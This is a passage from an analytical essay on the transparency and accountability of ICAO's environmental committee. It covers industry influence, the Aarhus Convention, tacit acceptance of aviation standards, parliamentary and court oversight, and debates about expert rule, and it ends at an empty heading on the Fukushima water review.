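The most recent attendance figures come from *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025), by InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks how companies affect climate policy. The report compares the numbers of industry and environmental delegates at CAEP's plenary meetings, reviews ICAO's transparency rules, and examines how closely ICAO's climate policy followed the positions of industry groups such as IATA. At the February 2025 meeting, industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones 14 to 1. The ratio at the previous meeting was 10 to 1, according to e-mc2.gr's *Revealed*. Over the four plenary meetings since the Paris Agreement, industry supplied about 31% of all delegates.

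InfluenceMap describes its work as objective and says it takes no position on government policy, but it calls regulation "much-needed" and puts "corporate capture" in the report's title, so the report is best read as advocacy. Its count of delegates is more reliable than its conclusion, but the count needs context. If industry's share in February 2025 was close to its average of 31%, about 2% of delegates came from environmental groups and roughly two-thirds from governments and other bodies. ICAO replied in Eco-Business' *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks* that only countries make decisions, while observers provide technical expertise.

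This reply is less convincing because government delegations don't consist only of officials. InfluenceMap found more than 20 people who represented states while working for aviation or fossil fuel companies. ICAO responded that states do not tell it whether their representatives also work for firms. Climate Home News found that at CAEP's February 2019 meeting, the French delegation's advisers included someone from France's aerospace trade association, and the Russian delegation's included the head of Russia's. An industry group defended the practice as a source of technical expertise. It may be, but ICAO already admits industry experts as observers, and everyone knows whom those observers represent.

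InfluenceMap alleges policy capture, which the OECD defines as decisions that mainly reflect the interests of a narrow group. A head count can't establish this. The more relevant evidence is InfluenceMap's report that IATA proposed CORSIA, helped to develop it and then campaigned successfully to weaken it. But governments also had their own reasons to want lenient rules. Brazil, China and India, which had hosted many of the projects in an older UN offset scheme, pushed for CORSIA to accept that scheme's credits. The evidence is strong that industry had much better access than its critics, but weaker that it controlled the result.

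If the meetings were opened, environmental groups would probably still struggle to send as many people as airlines and manufacturers. Outsiders can attend the Assembly, and the business aviation industry alone sent 24 people there in 2025, its largest delegation ever (IBAC, 2025). Open meetings would at least let environmental groups publicise what they heard.

### The Aarhus Convention

Campaigners argue that European governments are breaking the Aarhus Convention by going along with CAEP's secrecy. The convention, which governments negotiated through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), gives people rights to environmental information, to take part in environmental decisions and to go to court. In 2019 it had 47 parties, including the EU and all its member states. ICAO is not a party, so the complaint is against the governments for how they behave there.

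Under Article 3(7) of UNECE's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-making* (1998), each party "shall promote" the convention's principles in international organisations that deal with the environment. This is a duty to try, so a government that argued for opening CAEP and lost would have met it. A government that never raised the subject would find it harder to show that it had complied.

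Article 4 is more demanding because a government can comply without anyone else's agreement. Public authorities must give the environmental information they hold to people who ask for it. They can refuse if disclosure would harm international relations or reveal legitimate trade secrets, but they must interpret these exceptions narrowly and release whatever they can separate from the exempt material. The commercial exception does not cover information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. A government that withholds an entire paper on aircraft emissions because it contains some confidential engine data would therefore seem to breach Article 4, unless another exception applies. In the Dutch MEP's case, the international relations exception succeeded.

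The convention's parties explained the duty to promote its principles in the Almaty Guidelines, adopted as part of UNECE's *Promoting the Application of the Principles of the Aarhus Convention* (2005). According to the guidelines, international bodies should put official documents containing environmental information online and charge no more than a reasonable price. They should let the affected public into meetings, including those of subsidiary groups, unless there is a reasonable, clearly stated basis for exclusion. People who attend should be able to see the relevant papers, circulate statements and speak, at a stage when "options are still open". Organisers can limit numbers for practical reasons but should choose participants by clear criteria and guard against undue economic influence.

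CAEP does not meet most of these guidelines. Its one environmental observer may see papers and speak, but may not share those papers with the people it represents. The guidelines are only recommendations, though, and governments should apply them "to the extent appropriate" to each organisation's rules and character. That wording gives a government that prefers secrecy wide discretion to limit access.

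The International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation called on the Aarhus governments, in a note presented in Geneva in June 2019, to seek open CAEP meetings, published documents and a right for organisations to apply for observer status. It also called for ICAO to invite public comments and for governments to share CAEP papers with their parliaments. The note was a political appeal rather than a case before the convention's Compliance Committee, so it could not lead to a formal finding that anyone had broken the law.

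Governments returned to the subject in November 2025. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the eighth session* (2025) included a draft decision on promoting the convention's principles in international forums. The parties presumably adopted it, since they adopted more than 30 decisions and postponed only one, on Britain's compliance, according to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025).

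Enforcing the convention will be difficult in any case because its secretariat is running out of money. The parties decided at the same meeting to keep contributions voluntary, and only about $20,000 was available for 2026. By July 2026, Martins was accusing the parties in *Aarhus Convention* (2026) of letting the treaty wither by withholding funds. Governments that cannot keep their own transparency treaty running are unlikely to put much effort into ICAO's transparency.

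### ICAO's reasons for secrecy

An ICAO spokesperson told Climate Home News in 2019 that he was "befuddled" by the criticism and that ICAO "welcomed and encouraged" scrutiny. According to Carbon Market Watch, ICAO was also blocking social media accounts that raised the climate impact of flying. But ICAO and its industry partners offered some serious arguments for confidentiality.

One reason for confidentiality is that CAEP needs commercial data. To set limits on engine emissions, it has to know what engines can achieve, and manufacturers will not share this if their competitors can read it. IATA warned that without a confidentiality agreement companies would share less and the quality of CAEP's work would suffer. This is a good reason to protect some documents but not all of them, and the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation says that few CAEP papers contain sensitive data. The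 coalition suggested that authors mark each paper as public or restricted and justify any restriction. That would protect an engine maker's test results without hiding a government's opinion about them.

The other argument is that people speak more frankly in private. IATA feared that more publicity would make the Council's discussions more political, and an industry coalition, the Air Transport Action Group, argued that ICAO moves faster than the UN climate talks because its discussions are less of a "political show". This is probably partly right, since delegates may find it harder to compromise when they know that voters are listening. A campaign group, the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation, conceded part of the point in *Transparency and Process on Environmental Issues* (2013). It accepted that working papers should stay within CAEP until it reached a decision and asked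 ICAO to publish them afterwards. Delayed publication would still make some delegates more cautious, but it would protect the negotiation.

Other UN bodies have fewer restrictions. The UN climate talks use no confidentiality agreements, publish position papers, and accept submissions even from organisations without observer status. However, they negotiate broad commitments and have less need of manufacturers' data, which makes them an imperfect comparison. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, is a better one because it also writes technical standards for an international industry with commercial secrets. Delegates can attend its environmental meetings without signing a confidentiality agreement, and organisations can apply for observer status without having to share a single seat. According to the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation, people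 may publish the papers of the IMO's environment committee straight after a meeting, and members and observers can get audio recordings.

The IMO has also been criticised for its lack of openness, however. Transparency International's *UN shipping agency climate goals at risk* called on it to lift its restrictions on journalists, and Hicks's *Clear Sky and Transparent Sea* concluded that ICAO and the IMO both violate international standards on transparency. The comparison is still strong evidence against ICAO's claim to need blanket confidentiality, because a similar organisation writes similar standards without it. It doesn't show that openness produces good climate policy.

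### Reforms since 2022

ICAO says it is becoming more transparent as part of a "cultural transformation" launched in 2022. The Assembly called for further transparency reforms in 2025, and ICAO's *Annual Report 2025* credits that year's governance reforms with "greater transparency and flexibility". Most of the progress visible to outsiders concerns the Council. According to ICAO's *Transparency*, the organisation streamed six informal Council briefings in 2021, about 11.5 hours in all. It also publishes summaries of the Council's decisions on its website.

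These summaries are useful but limited. ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2025) for an open meeting on 24 November records that the Council disagreed to some extent with its governance committee about the qualifications for senior staff, but not which states disagreed or why. The summary for the 21 November meeting begins at paragraph 5, because the part covering the closed session is marked "Not available".

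CAEP has changed much less. By 2019 ICAO had reviewed the committee's rules and agreed to share more information with non-member states, but not with the public. InfluenceMap's *Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025) found no improvement in transparency since 2022. At the February 2025 meeting, some CAEP members proposed a group to discuss the committee's governance. In December that year, after a CAEP steering group met in Singapore, European officials held one debriefing for a wider group of specialists and another only for CAEP's members, observers and experts, according to ECAC's *Environment experts meet to review outcomes of first CAEP/14 Steering Group meeting* (2025). Information therefore reaches people outside the committee, but mainly other specialists.

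### How the IAEA compares

The IAEA posts its draft standards online during the comment period, so people who live near a reactor can read a proposed rule while it can still be changed, without joining an organisation or signing anything. They can complain about it to their regulator, their member of parliament or a newspaper. The IAEA's drafting manual and its committees' terms of reference are also public, so outsiders can check whether the agency has followed its procedures.

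Citizens can read the IAEA's drafts online, but their comments have to go through governments. An environmental group with a seat at CAEP can make its case to the experts in person, which may do more to improve a draft than letting the public read it online. The IAEA's arrangement is better for public accountability, because citizens who can read a draft can put pressure on their own government, whereas CAEP's observers must keep what they learn confidential.

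The IAEA's openness also has limits. Observers need its permission to attend the review committees, and the Board of Governors normally meets in private. Still, the IAEA publishes draft safety standards without revealing the nuclear industry's trade secrets or information that could help saboteurs. ICAO could presumably publish a draft rule on carbon credits without revealing sensitive information either.

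## How standards take effect without a vote in parliament

A new ICAO standard can take effect within three months after the Council sends it to member states, and no national parliament has to vote on it. IAEA standards can also become part of national law without such a vote. Defenders of this system say that voters still control it, because they elect the parliaments that oversee the ministers who send the delegates.

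### From the voter to the text

| Link | Means of control | Where control weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Voters to parliament | Elections | Hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of aviation or nuclear standards |
| Parliament to minister | Questions, budgets and, in some systems, dismissal | Ministers can usually agree to a standard without asking parliament first |
| Minister to delegate | Instructions | The delegate knows the subject much better than the minister |
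| Delegate to experts | Nominations and comments on drafts | ICAO expects its panel members and commissioners to set aside their governments' views |
| Experts to adopted text | A vote of states, for some standards | Most states have no seat on the ICAO Council, and the others can outvote a state that has one |

Ministers probably lose the most control to their own delegates. Stewart (2005) points out in *U.S. Administrative Law* that officials who represent their country in an international body also become members of it and may acquire a personal stake in its success. The same officials often write the national rule that implements what they agreed abroad. If the public then objects, the officials have to judge criticism of their own agreement, and Stewart warns that the reasons they give may be rationalisations of a decision already made.

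Some ministers may prefer that standards take effect without a vote in parliament. Stewart quotes the political scientist Robert Putnam, who wrote that international negotiations sometimes let leaders do "what they privately wish to do, but are powerless to do domestically". A transport minister who could not get an unpopular rule through parliament might support it at ICAO and then present it at home as an international obligation.

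### Silence as agreement

Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, only a majority of member states can block an adopted standard, a rule called tacit acceptance. States have three months to object, or longer if the Council allows it. Fidalgo de Freitas distinguishes the effective date, after which the Council can change the standard only by formal amendment, from the date when states must start to apply it, generally four months later. A parliament that first hears of a standard when the Council adopts it therefore has roughly seven months before the standard applies.

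By contrast, a government that does nothing has not agreed to an amendment to the Convention itself. The amendment that added four seats to the Council waited almost ten years for enough ratifications. ICAO amended the annexes, which contain its technical rules, 378 times in the Convention's first ten years and around 800 times by 1996, according to Fidalgo de Freitas. If every change had needed ratification, the rules would have fallen decades behind the aircraft.

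Some form of tacit acceptance is therefore hard to avoid, but it does not have to cover every standard. Many members of parliament might want to debate a limit on carbon emissions, but Article 90 applies the same procedure to it as to a new chart symbol, which few would want to debate.

### Filing a difference

A government can still opt out of a standard alone, even if it cannot find 96 others to object with it. Under Article 38, a state that finds it "impracticable" to comply, or "deems it necessary" to have different rules, must notify ICAO of the difference. The standard remains in force for the other members, and ICAO tells them about the difference so that their airlines and pilots know what to expect.

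States have a broad legal right to differ, because each judges for itself whether a different rule is necessary. But Article 38 gives a state only 60 days from the adoption of an amendment to report that it will not change its own rules. In practice, Fidalgo de Freitas notes, the Council's resolution sets the date. Few legislatures could debate and vote on a technical amendment in 60 days, so officials normally decide.

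Filing a difference can also make it harder to fly abroad. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that fails an international airworthiness standard must have the failure recorded on its certificate, and it needs permission from every foreign country it enters.

Scholars disagree about whether a standard binds states that do not notify differences from it. Article 37 commits states only to "collaborate in securing the highest practicable degree of uniformity", which could mean a duty to comply or only a duty to try. According to Fidalgo de Freitas, scholars agree that a standard has no binding force until the period for notifying differences ends. Any force it has after that comes from the state's failure to notify, even if the failure was an oversight. Scholars also disagree about whether the Council's power is legislative, quasi-legislative or administrative. The label matters because most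 people would want elected representatives to approve legislation but would leave administrative rules to officials.

ICAO comes closest to being a legislature over the high seas, where no state can opt out of its rules of the air. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention applies those rules there, so a government must ensure that its aircraft obey a rule even if it opposed the rule or never had a vote on it.

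At ICAO, a state's silence is poor evidence that it agrees with a standard or even complies with it. Between 1984 and 1994, fewer than half of ICAO's members reported any differences between their own practices and its standards. The rest are very unlikely to have complied with everything, and Fidalgo de Freitas writes that nobody knew accurately which standards each country had implemented. Many governments had presumably failed to answer. ICAO later began compulsory safety audits and by 2007 had audited practically every member, which made it easier to tell whether a silent state was complying.

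The airlines' association, IATA, also puts pressure on airlines directly by requiring members to pass a safety audit based mostly on ICAO's standards. An airline whose government has filed a difference may therefore still have to meet the international standard.

### How a non-binding nuclear standard becomes law

The IAEA does not need tacit acceptance, because its standards bind a state only if the state accepts the agency's help or another body makes them binding. National regulators copy the standards into their own rules, and EU governments write them into directives.

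The limit on the public's exposure to radiation from regulated activities went through several of these stages. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a charity run by specialists, recommended a limit of 1 millisievert a year. The IAEA adopted the figure in its basic safety standards. EU governments also included it in a 2013 directive, which every member state has to put into national law. They adopted the directive under the Euratom treaty, which covers nuclear energy and gives the European Parliament only a right to be consulted. On most other subjects, Parliament has to approve EU legislation.

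The IAEA's transport regulations enter European law less directly. Road and rail agreements draw on them, and a 2008 EU directive applies those agreements to journeys within member states. The revised requirements that the IAEA's Board approved in November 2025 will therefore probably apply to a lorry on a domestic trip in Spain without the Spanish parliament voting on the IAEA's text.

Countries can face strong pressure to adopt a non-binding standard, as happened in banking. In 1988 the Basel Committee of central bankers and bank regulators agreed on how much capital large international banks in about a dozen rich countries should hold. More than 100 countries adopted the standards (Barr and Miller 2006, *Global Administrative Law*). Many had little choice, because their banks needed access to the main financial markets, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank treated adoption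 as a sign of sound policy.

Critics say national enactment of the Basel rules is a formality in which regulators rubber-stamp what they have already agreed abroad. Barr and Miller reply that the regulators also put the rules through public consultation at home, and that the international process can help in countries where powerful insiders block reform. Their reply holds only if the consultation can still change the rules.

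The IAEA has much less leverage than the Basel Committee. A country that ignores a Safety Guide does not lose access to foreign capital, and one with its own nuclear experts can choose which recommendations to follow. The IAEA's leverage is closer to Basel's when a country is building its first reactor, because that country cannot refuse the standards without giving up the agency's help.

### The weight of standards in trade law

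The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) make it legally safer for a government to follow an international standard than to depart from one. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their product regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows such a standard and has a legitimate aim, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another government can try to rebut the presumption. The agreement does not list approved standard-setters, so standards from private bodies such as ISO and the IEC can qualify.

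A second agreement, on food safety and animal and plant health, goes further. Under it, a measure that conforms to an international standard is deemed necessary to protect health and presumed consistent with the agreement. A government that wants stricter protection has to justify it scientifically.

The best-known dispute was over the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, adopted limits for hormone residues by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO, and in 1998 the EU lost because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The Codex limits were voluntary, but the vote made it harder for the EU to keep a popular ban, because rules that followed the limits would have been presumed to comply with WTO law.

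The WTO's Appellate Body softened the rule in that case by holding that a government has to defend its departure from a standard only after the complainant has made a plausible case. The threat of losing has also weakened. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals, so a government that loses can stall by appealing.

*Accountability and Legitimacy in Global Health and Safety Governance* points to a less formal control, the WTO committee where governments debate one another's health measures. The committee makes governments more accountable to each other, but it does little for people who object to the standard itself, because they have no seat on it.

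### What parliaments get to see

In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires ministers to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, but it does not require a debate or a vote in either House. The House of Commons can block ratification for as long as it keeps voting against it. If the House of Lords objects, a minister only has to explain why the treaty should still be ratified.

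The Act does not cover technical amendments. Its definition of a treaty excludes rules and decisions made under an existing treaty, unless they amend the treaty itself. ICAO's annexes are not part of the Chicago Convention, so a new standard in them does not amend it. Parliament therefore has a say over an amendment that adds seats to ICAO's Council, but not over the standards that the Council adopts.

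Parliament may get another chance to object when a standard needs British legislation. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 lets the government carry out ICAO's annexes through an Air Navigation Order, which generally stands unless either House votes to annul it. Such votes almost never succeed. Parliament's silence therefore works much like a government's silence at ICAO, which counts as acceptance.

The EU is not a member of ICAO, but its member states must follow a common EU position there on subjects that EU law covers. Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, adopts this position on a proposal from the European Commission. In a 2014 case about wine standards, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that this procedure applies even to bodies the EU has not joined, and to non-binding recommendations that decisively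 influence EU law.

The European Parliament has no vote on the common position that European governments take at ICAO in Montreal, although an aviation law that the Commission proposes on the same subject needs its approval. Article 218(10) entitles Parliament to full information at every stage, but its members can do little with papers that ICAO's confidentiality rules prevent them from discussing in public.

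The European Parliament regains some influence when the EU turns ICAO's standards into law. The EU's 2018 aviation safety regulation, which Parliament approved, requires aircraft to meet the emissions standards in a particular version of ICAO's environmental annex. When ICAO amends the annex, the Commission can update the regulation to refer to the new version, and the update takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

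In the United States, agencies must notify Congress of regulatory agreements with foreign counterparts, but Stewart points out that they do so only after concluding them. Congress extended this duty to important non-binding instruments in 2022, but agencies still report them only afterwards.

The US public is sometimes better placed than Congress, because agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. "Foreign affairs functions" are exempt, and Stewart says courts have tended to read this exemption fairly broadly. In one case, truck drivers lost a challenge to the transport department's decision to recognise Mexican driving licences without consulting anyone.

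Food standards are an exception because US law requires the food and agriculture agencies to announce which international food safety standards are under consideration, so people can comment before American officials negotiate. Stewart found no consistent policy of this kind across the government in 2005. Extending the duty to aviation and nuclear standards would be a modest reform, and it would let the public comment while the text could still change.

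### *NRDC v. EPA*

American judges have resisted treating the decisions of international bodies as law. The main case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect that layer, required developed countries to stop producing and consuming the pesticide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's members approved. In March 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, including up to 7,659 tonnes of new production and consumption. They also agreed that governments should take existing stocks into account.

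The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group, argued that the EPA should have subtracted the existing stocks and reserved them for critical users. The group's expert expected the new production and consumption to cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against NRDC, holding that the treaty members' decisions were not "law" that an American court could enforce. If they were, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court avoided ruling on whether the Constitution permits this by reading the treaty as an "ongoing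 international political commitment". It gave the example of a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and wrote that nobody would think this agreement had changed American law.

The ruling is narrower than this example suggests. The treaty left the conditions for critical uses entirely to later agreement, so the decisions did not interpret its text. Judge Edwards stressed this in a separate opinion and called the holding "precise and limited".

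Congress can also give an international decision domestic force. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten its timetables through "adjustments" that need no ratification, and Congress expressly included adjustments in its definition of the treaty. But for methyl bromide, it told the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. A fixed date like this lets a legislature adopt an international rule without accepting every later version.

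By the same reasoning, a SARP would probably have no force in American courts until Congress or an agency adopts it. This prevents other governments from writing American law in place of Congress. It also weakens accountability, since NRDC could not make the EPA keep to conditions the United States itself had accepted.

### Whether states still consent

The legal scholar Nico Krisch argued in *The Decay of Consent* (2014) that consent is losing ground as the basis of international rules. If every state must agree to a rule, any one of them can hold up action on a shared problem or benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. Krisch found that formal international law still mostly required consent, but that governments were working around it through informal bodies, or through powerful states acting alone or in small groups. The Basel Committee fits this account well. ICAO fits less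 neatly because its members keep a formal right to refuse a standard, although the practical value of that right is open to question.

One defence of ICAO is that its members consented in advance by accepting the Chicago Convention, which includes the articles on tacit acceptance and which they can leave with one year's notice. The Convention took effect on 4 April 1947, according to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), so a voter who was 21 that day would now be 100. Its age alone does not discredit it, since many countries have older constitutions.

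The greater difficulty is that the original consent was open-ended. Article 37 of the Chicago Convention lists subjects such as log books and airport markings, then adds other matters concerning the "safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation". Nobody who approved the convention in the 1940s could have known that ICAO would use its powers to limit carbon emissions.

The right to leave the treaty does not answer this objection, because governments cannot realistically use it. A country that left would lose the treaty's guarantee that other members recognise its aircraft certificates, as well as its say in future rules. No government would accept those losses to escape a single standard, so in practice a state can refuse one only by filing a difference.

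ICAO's first carbon dioxide standard for aeroplanes, adopted in 2017, illustrates how practical it is for a government to depart from an ICAO standard. The standard reflects what existing aircraft can achieve. A government that wanted a weaker rule could file a difference, but other countries would not have to recognise certificates that fell below ICAO's minimum. A government could also adopt a stricter rule, because ICAO's standards are minimums, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *State of California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023). But it would still have to recognise foreign certificates that met ICAO's minimum, so the extra cost would fall mainly on its own manufacturers.

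The EPA chose to "match the scope, stringency, and timing" of ICAO's standard. Twelve states, the District of Columbia and three non-profit groups sued for a stricter rule. They argued, among other things, that the EPA had handed its power to an international body by always following ICAO. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the EPA had made the rule itself after inviting public comments.

However, the court accepted that the EPA's decision to match ICAO ruled out stricter alternatives, so the agency did not have to study them exhaustively. Members of the public could comment on the proposed limit, but they could change it only by persuading the EPA to abandon its main aim of matching ICAO. Stewart's worry about officials defending a settled deal applies here, although the EPA had good reasons for the deal. Almost three-quarters of the emissions came from aircraft that American regulators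 had no authority over, and the agency feared that a separate American standard would undermine cooperation on stricter ones later.

Adopting an ICAO standard does not guarantee much benefit. When the EPA adopted ICAO's standard for particles from aircraft engines, it did not expect air quality to improve for people living near airports, according to an American Bar Association article.

The carbon dioxide standard also survived three changes of president. The Obama administration negotiated it in 2016, according to the EPA's *Statement on Airplane Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards Litigation* (2021). The first Trump administration issued the American rule in January 2021, and the Biden administration's lawyers defended it in court. In February 2026, under the second Trump administration, the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles endanger the public, along with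 the vehicle standards based on it. The agency left its separate finding for aircraft engines in place, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* (2026).

The US administration was dismantling climate rules for cars but kept one for planes. E&E News' *EPA dropped climate rules for cars and trucks. What about planes?* attributes the difference to Boeing and other manufacturers, which need federal greenhouse gas standards to get their aircraft certified for sale and use abroad. This is strong evidence that opting out is costly. It does not show that ICAO imposed the standard on an unwilling country, because the United States had helped to negotiate it and its largest aircraft manufacturer benefited from a common rule.

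How much a country loses by refusing a standard also depends on what it makes. A state with no aircraft industry could file a difference to the carbon dioxide standard and lose little, but this would hardly affect the world's aircraft. The United States had far more to lose because of its aircraft industry, which also meant that its refusal could affect the world's aircraft a great deal.

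## When governments and the public are asked to defer to experts

Refusing an international safety standard can have serious consequences, so most governments, and therefore their citizens, have to rely on the judgement of the specialists who wrote it. Specialists know far more than ministers do about metal fatigue and radiation doses, which is a good reason to believe their estimates but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger other people should accept.

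### Why democracies hand decisions to experts

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, a leading defender of independent regulators in Europe, thought that experts' greater knowledge, the simplest argument for expert rule, was not enough to justify it. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), he pointed out that elected politicians manage to write very detailed tax laws, and that parliaments and ministries can hire experts without giving them power.

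His own argument was that politicians hold office for a few years, so they gain little from a policy whose benefits come after the next election, and no parliament can stop a later one from reversing it. This makes their promises hard to believe. Once an electricity company has built a power station, for example, a government can win votes by forcing prices below cost, and a company that expects this will not build. An independent regulator can keep a promise that politicians would be tempted to break. Nearly 30 American states set up commissions to regulate utilities between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think the aim was to stop city governments from frightening off investors.

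This argument applies well to safety. Ministers have little electoral incentive to require a stronger reactor building, because it costs money now and the benefit is an accident that does not happen, perhaps 30 years later under a different government.

Majone argued that credibility matters even more across borders, because a government cannot force foreigners to go along with a policy they distrust. Suppose several countries agree to fine industrial polluters heavily. Each will be tempted to go easy on its own firms, and the others will struggle to tell whether it has. A supranational regulator makes the agreement more believable. National aviation authorities face a similar temptation, because they supervise airlines their own economies depend on. But this argument mainly supports having a body that checks what states do. ICAO audits its members and leaves enforcement to them, so it provides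 only part of what Majone wanted from a regulator.

Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, defended delegation by arguing that critics judge international organisations against an ideal in which informed citizens take part in everything, which no real democracy meets. Real democracies keep some decisions away from voters because few people have time to master subjects such as drug approval, and they rely on courts to protect minorities from majorities. They also insulate some officials from lobbying, because a small group with a lot at stake, such as producers who want tariffs, often defeats a large public that barely notices the cost. An insulated body may therefore represent what most people want better than a more directly democratic one would. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, went further, arguing that international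 institutions can improve democracy at home, partly by restraining special interests.

The point about lobbying does not fit ICAO well. Airline passengers and people who live under flight paths are the kind of scattered public that Moravcsik had in mind, but ICAO's environmental committee, CAEP, shuts out the public much more effectively than industry. Insulation helps the majority only if it also limits lobbyists' access. Wider participation would not necessarily fix this. Steffek (2014), in *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations*, warned that some ways of widening it would give more power to strong countries and well-organised industries. This is plausible for aviation, since airlines can pay for many more delegates than a residents' group can.

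Moravcsik also doubted that his favourable verdict on the EU would hold elsewhere. That verdict depended on member states that were democratic, technically competent and still influential. Many of ICAO's members lack free elections, enough specialists to judge a draft standard, or both. For their citizens, domestic control cannot make up for weak control at ICAO.

### What aviation's safety record can prove

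Defenders of expert rule can also point to aviation's safety record. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra estimated that an airline passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack was about one in 13.7 million per boarding between 2018 and 2022. Between 1968 and 1977 it was one in 350,000, or about 39 times as high.

Individual years vary widely around this trend. ICAO counted 95 accidents and 296 deaths on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, compared with 66 accidents and 72 deaths in 2023. The crash of one Jeju Air flight at Muan, South Korea, caused 179 of the 2024 deaths. A single year's figures are therefore weak evidence of whether ICAO's standards have improved or got worse.

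Even the long-term trend cannot show how much ICAO's procedure contributed, because engines also became more reliable and crews trained in better simulators. Manufacturers and national regulators did the early work on several improvements, such as the systems that warn pilots of terrain ahead, and ICAO then helped to spread them. Isolating ICAO's effect would require comparing its members with similar countries outside the organisation, but almost every country is a member.

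Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their air safety records and found that the risk in the worst group was about 36 times the risk in the best. ICAO's standards apply to all three groups. Good standards do not protect passengers without money, competent inspectors and a government that lets them do their work. ICAO's standards could still be excellent, because a country may be dangerous as a result of not following them.

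Aviation's safety record also does not prove that the procedure is legitimate, because ICAO also produced the CORSIA offsetting scheme, which has a much weaker record. The records probably differ because airlines, passengers and governments all want fewer crashes but disagree about who should pay to reduce emissions. Majone thought regulators should have narrow goals so that outsiders could judge them by results. That works well when everybody shares the goal, but when people disagree about it, a body can look successful by one standard and fail by another.

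In *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, Steffek (2015) argued that output legitimacy requires results that serve the public interest, although the term is commonly treated as a synonym for effectiveness. To serve that interest, an organisation has to make well-informed decisions, restrain powerful factions and protect human rights. By this test, a low accident rate is a large part of aviation's output, but it does not measure aircraft noise or effects on the climate.

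### Objections to expert rule

The best-known sceptic is Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". His argument, which Moravcsik quotes, is that citizens of democratic countries find it notoriously hard to control their own government's foreign policy. It would therefore be surprising if they had as much control over decisions that many governments make together, with no competing parties or candidates to choose between.

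Moravcsik can accept nearly all of this. Technical regulation is not very democratic within countries either, so ICAO's lack of democracy does not show that it is illegitimate. But no single parliament can rewrite ICAO's mandate, and this matters when people become angry. A national regulator stays attentive because voters might change its mandate, and argument between parties helps people work out what they want.

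Theiler is more hopeful in *International functionalism and democracy*. He argues that people without a strong common identity can still commit to meeting shared needs democratically, so specialised international agencies need not be technocratic. He may be right, but the people who designed the present agencies had other priorities.

*International Organization as Technocratic Utopia* (Steffek, 2021) traces those priorities back to the nineteenth century, when philosophers and lawyers began to combine internationalism with the ideal of government by experts. Between the world wars, some writers imagined technocratic organisations that would not be bound by national territory. Technocracy was the dominant model for new international institutions from the 1940s to the 1960s, when ICAO and the IAEA were founded, and began to decline in the 1970s.

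*Tales of Function and Form* (Steffek, 2011) examines writers such as James Arthur Salter, who in 1921 proposed a model of international administration based on his wartime experience of Allied shipping, and David Mitrany, who wanted separate agencies for separate tasks. They contrasted competent administration with international politics, which they regarded as violent, polarising and irrational, a view that was easy to accept after the First World War. They promised better results, but they also valued the non-political form of the organisation for its own sake. When ICAO turned away members of the European Parliament in 2016 on the grounds that CAEP was technical, not political, it relied on a distinction that was about a century old.

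Steffek's history also complicates the appeal to results. In the 1940s and 1950s, supporters of international organisations mostly promised peace, while later supporters promised effective solutions to shared problems. Few people can see for themselves what an office in Montreal or Vienna has achieved, so they usually rely on what the organisation and its supporters tell them.

In *Learning to love the technocrats again*, Steffek argues that humanity needs expert-led organisations to deal with pandemics and climate change. But he worries about "technocratic paternalism", in which officials act on the interests they assume people have and never compare them with the interests people express. He accepts that these organisations need some protection from political pressure, provided that a broad debate about the public interest can take place when it is needed.

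Paternalism is hard to notice when a value judgement has a technical name. Radiation specialists use "optimisation" to mean keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable after considering economic and social factors, which requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Under the IAEA's standards, a source of radiation can also qualify for "exemption" from regulation if it is likely to give people no more than about 10 microsieverts a year, a hundredth of the public dose limit. Most people would probably agree that such a small risk does not need regulating, but that is still a value judgement that measurement alone cannot settle.

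Even Majone did not want regulators to settle such questions when the effects spread far beyond their field. A pollution rule might destroy jobs, for instance, and he wrote that "only electorally accountable policy-makers should resolve" the resulting conflicts of value. This division of responsibility is hard to apply in practice because technical and political questions seldom arise separately.

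### The Fukushima water review

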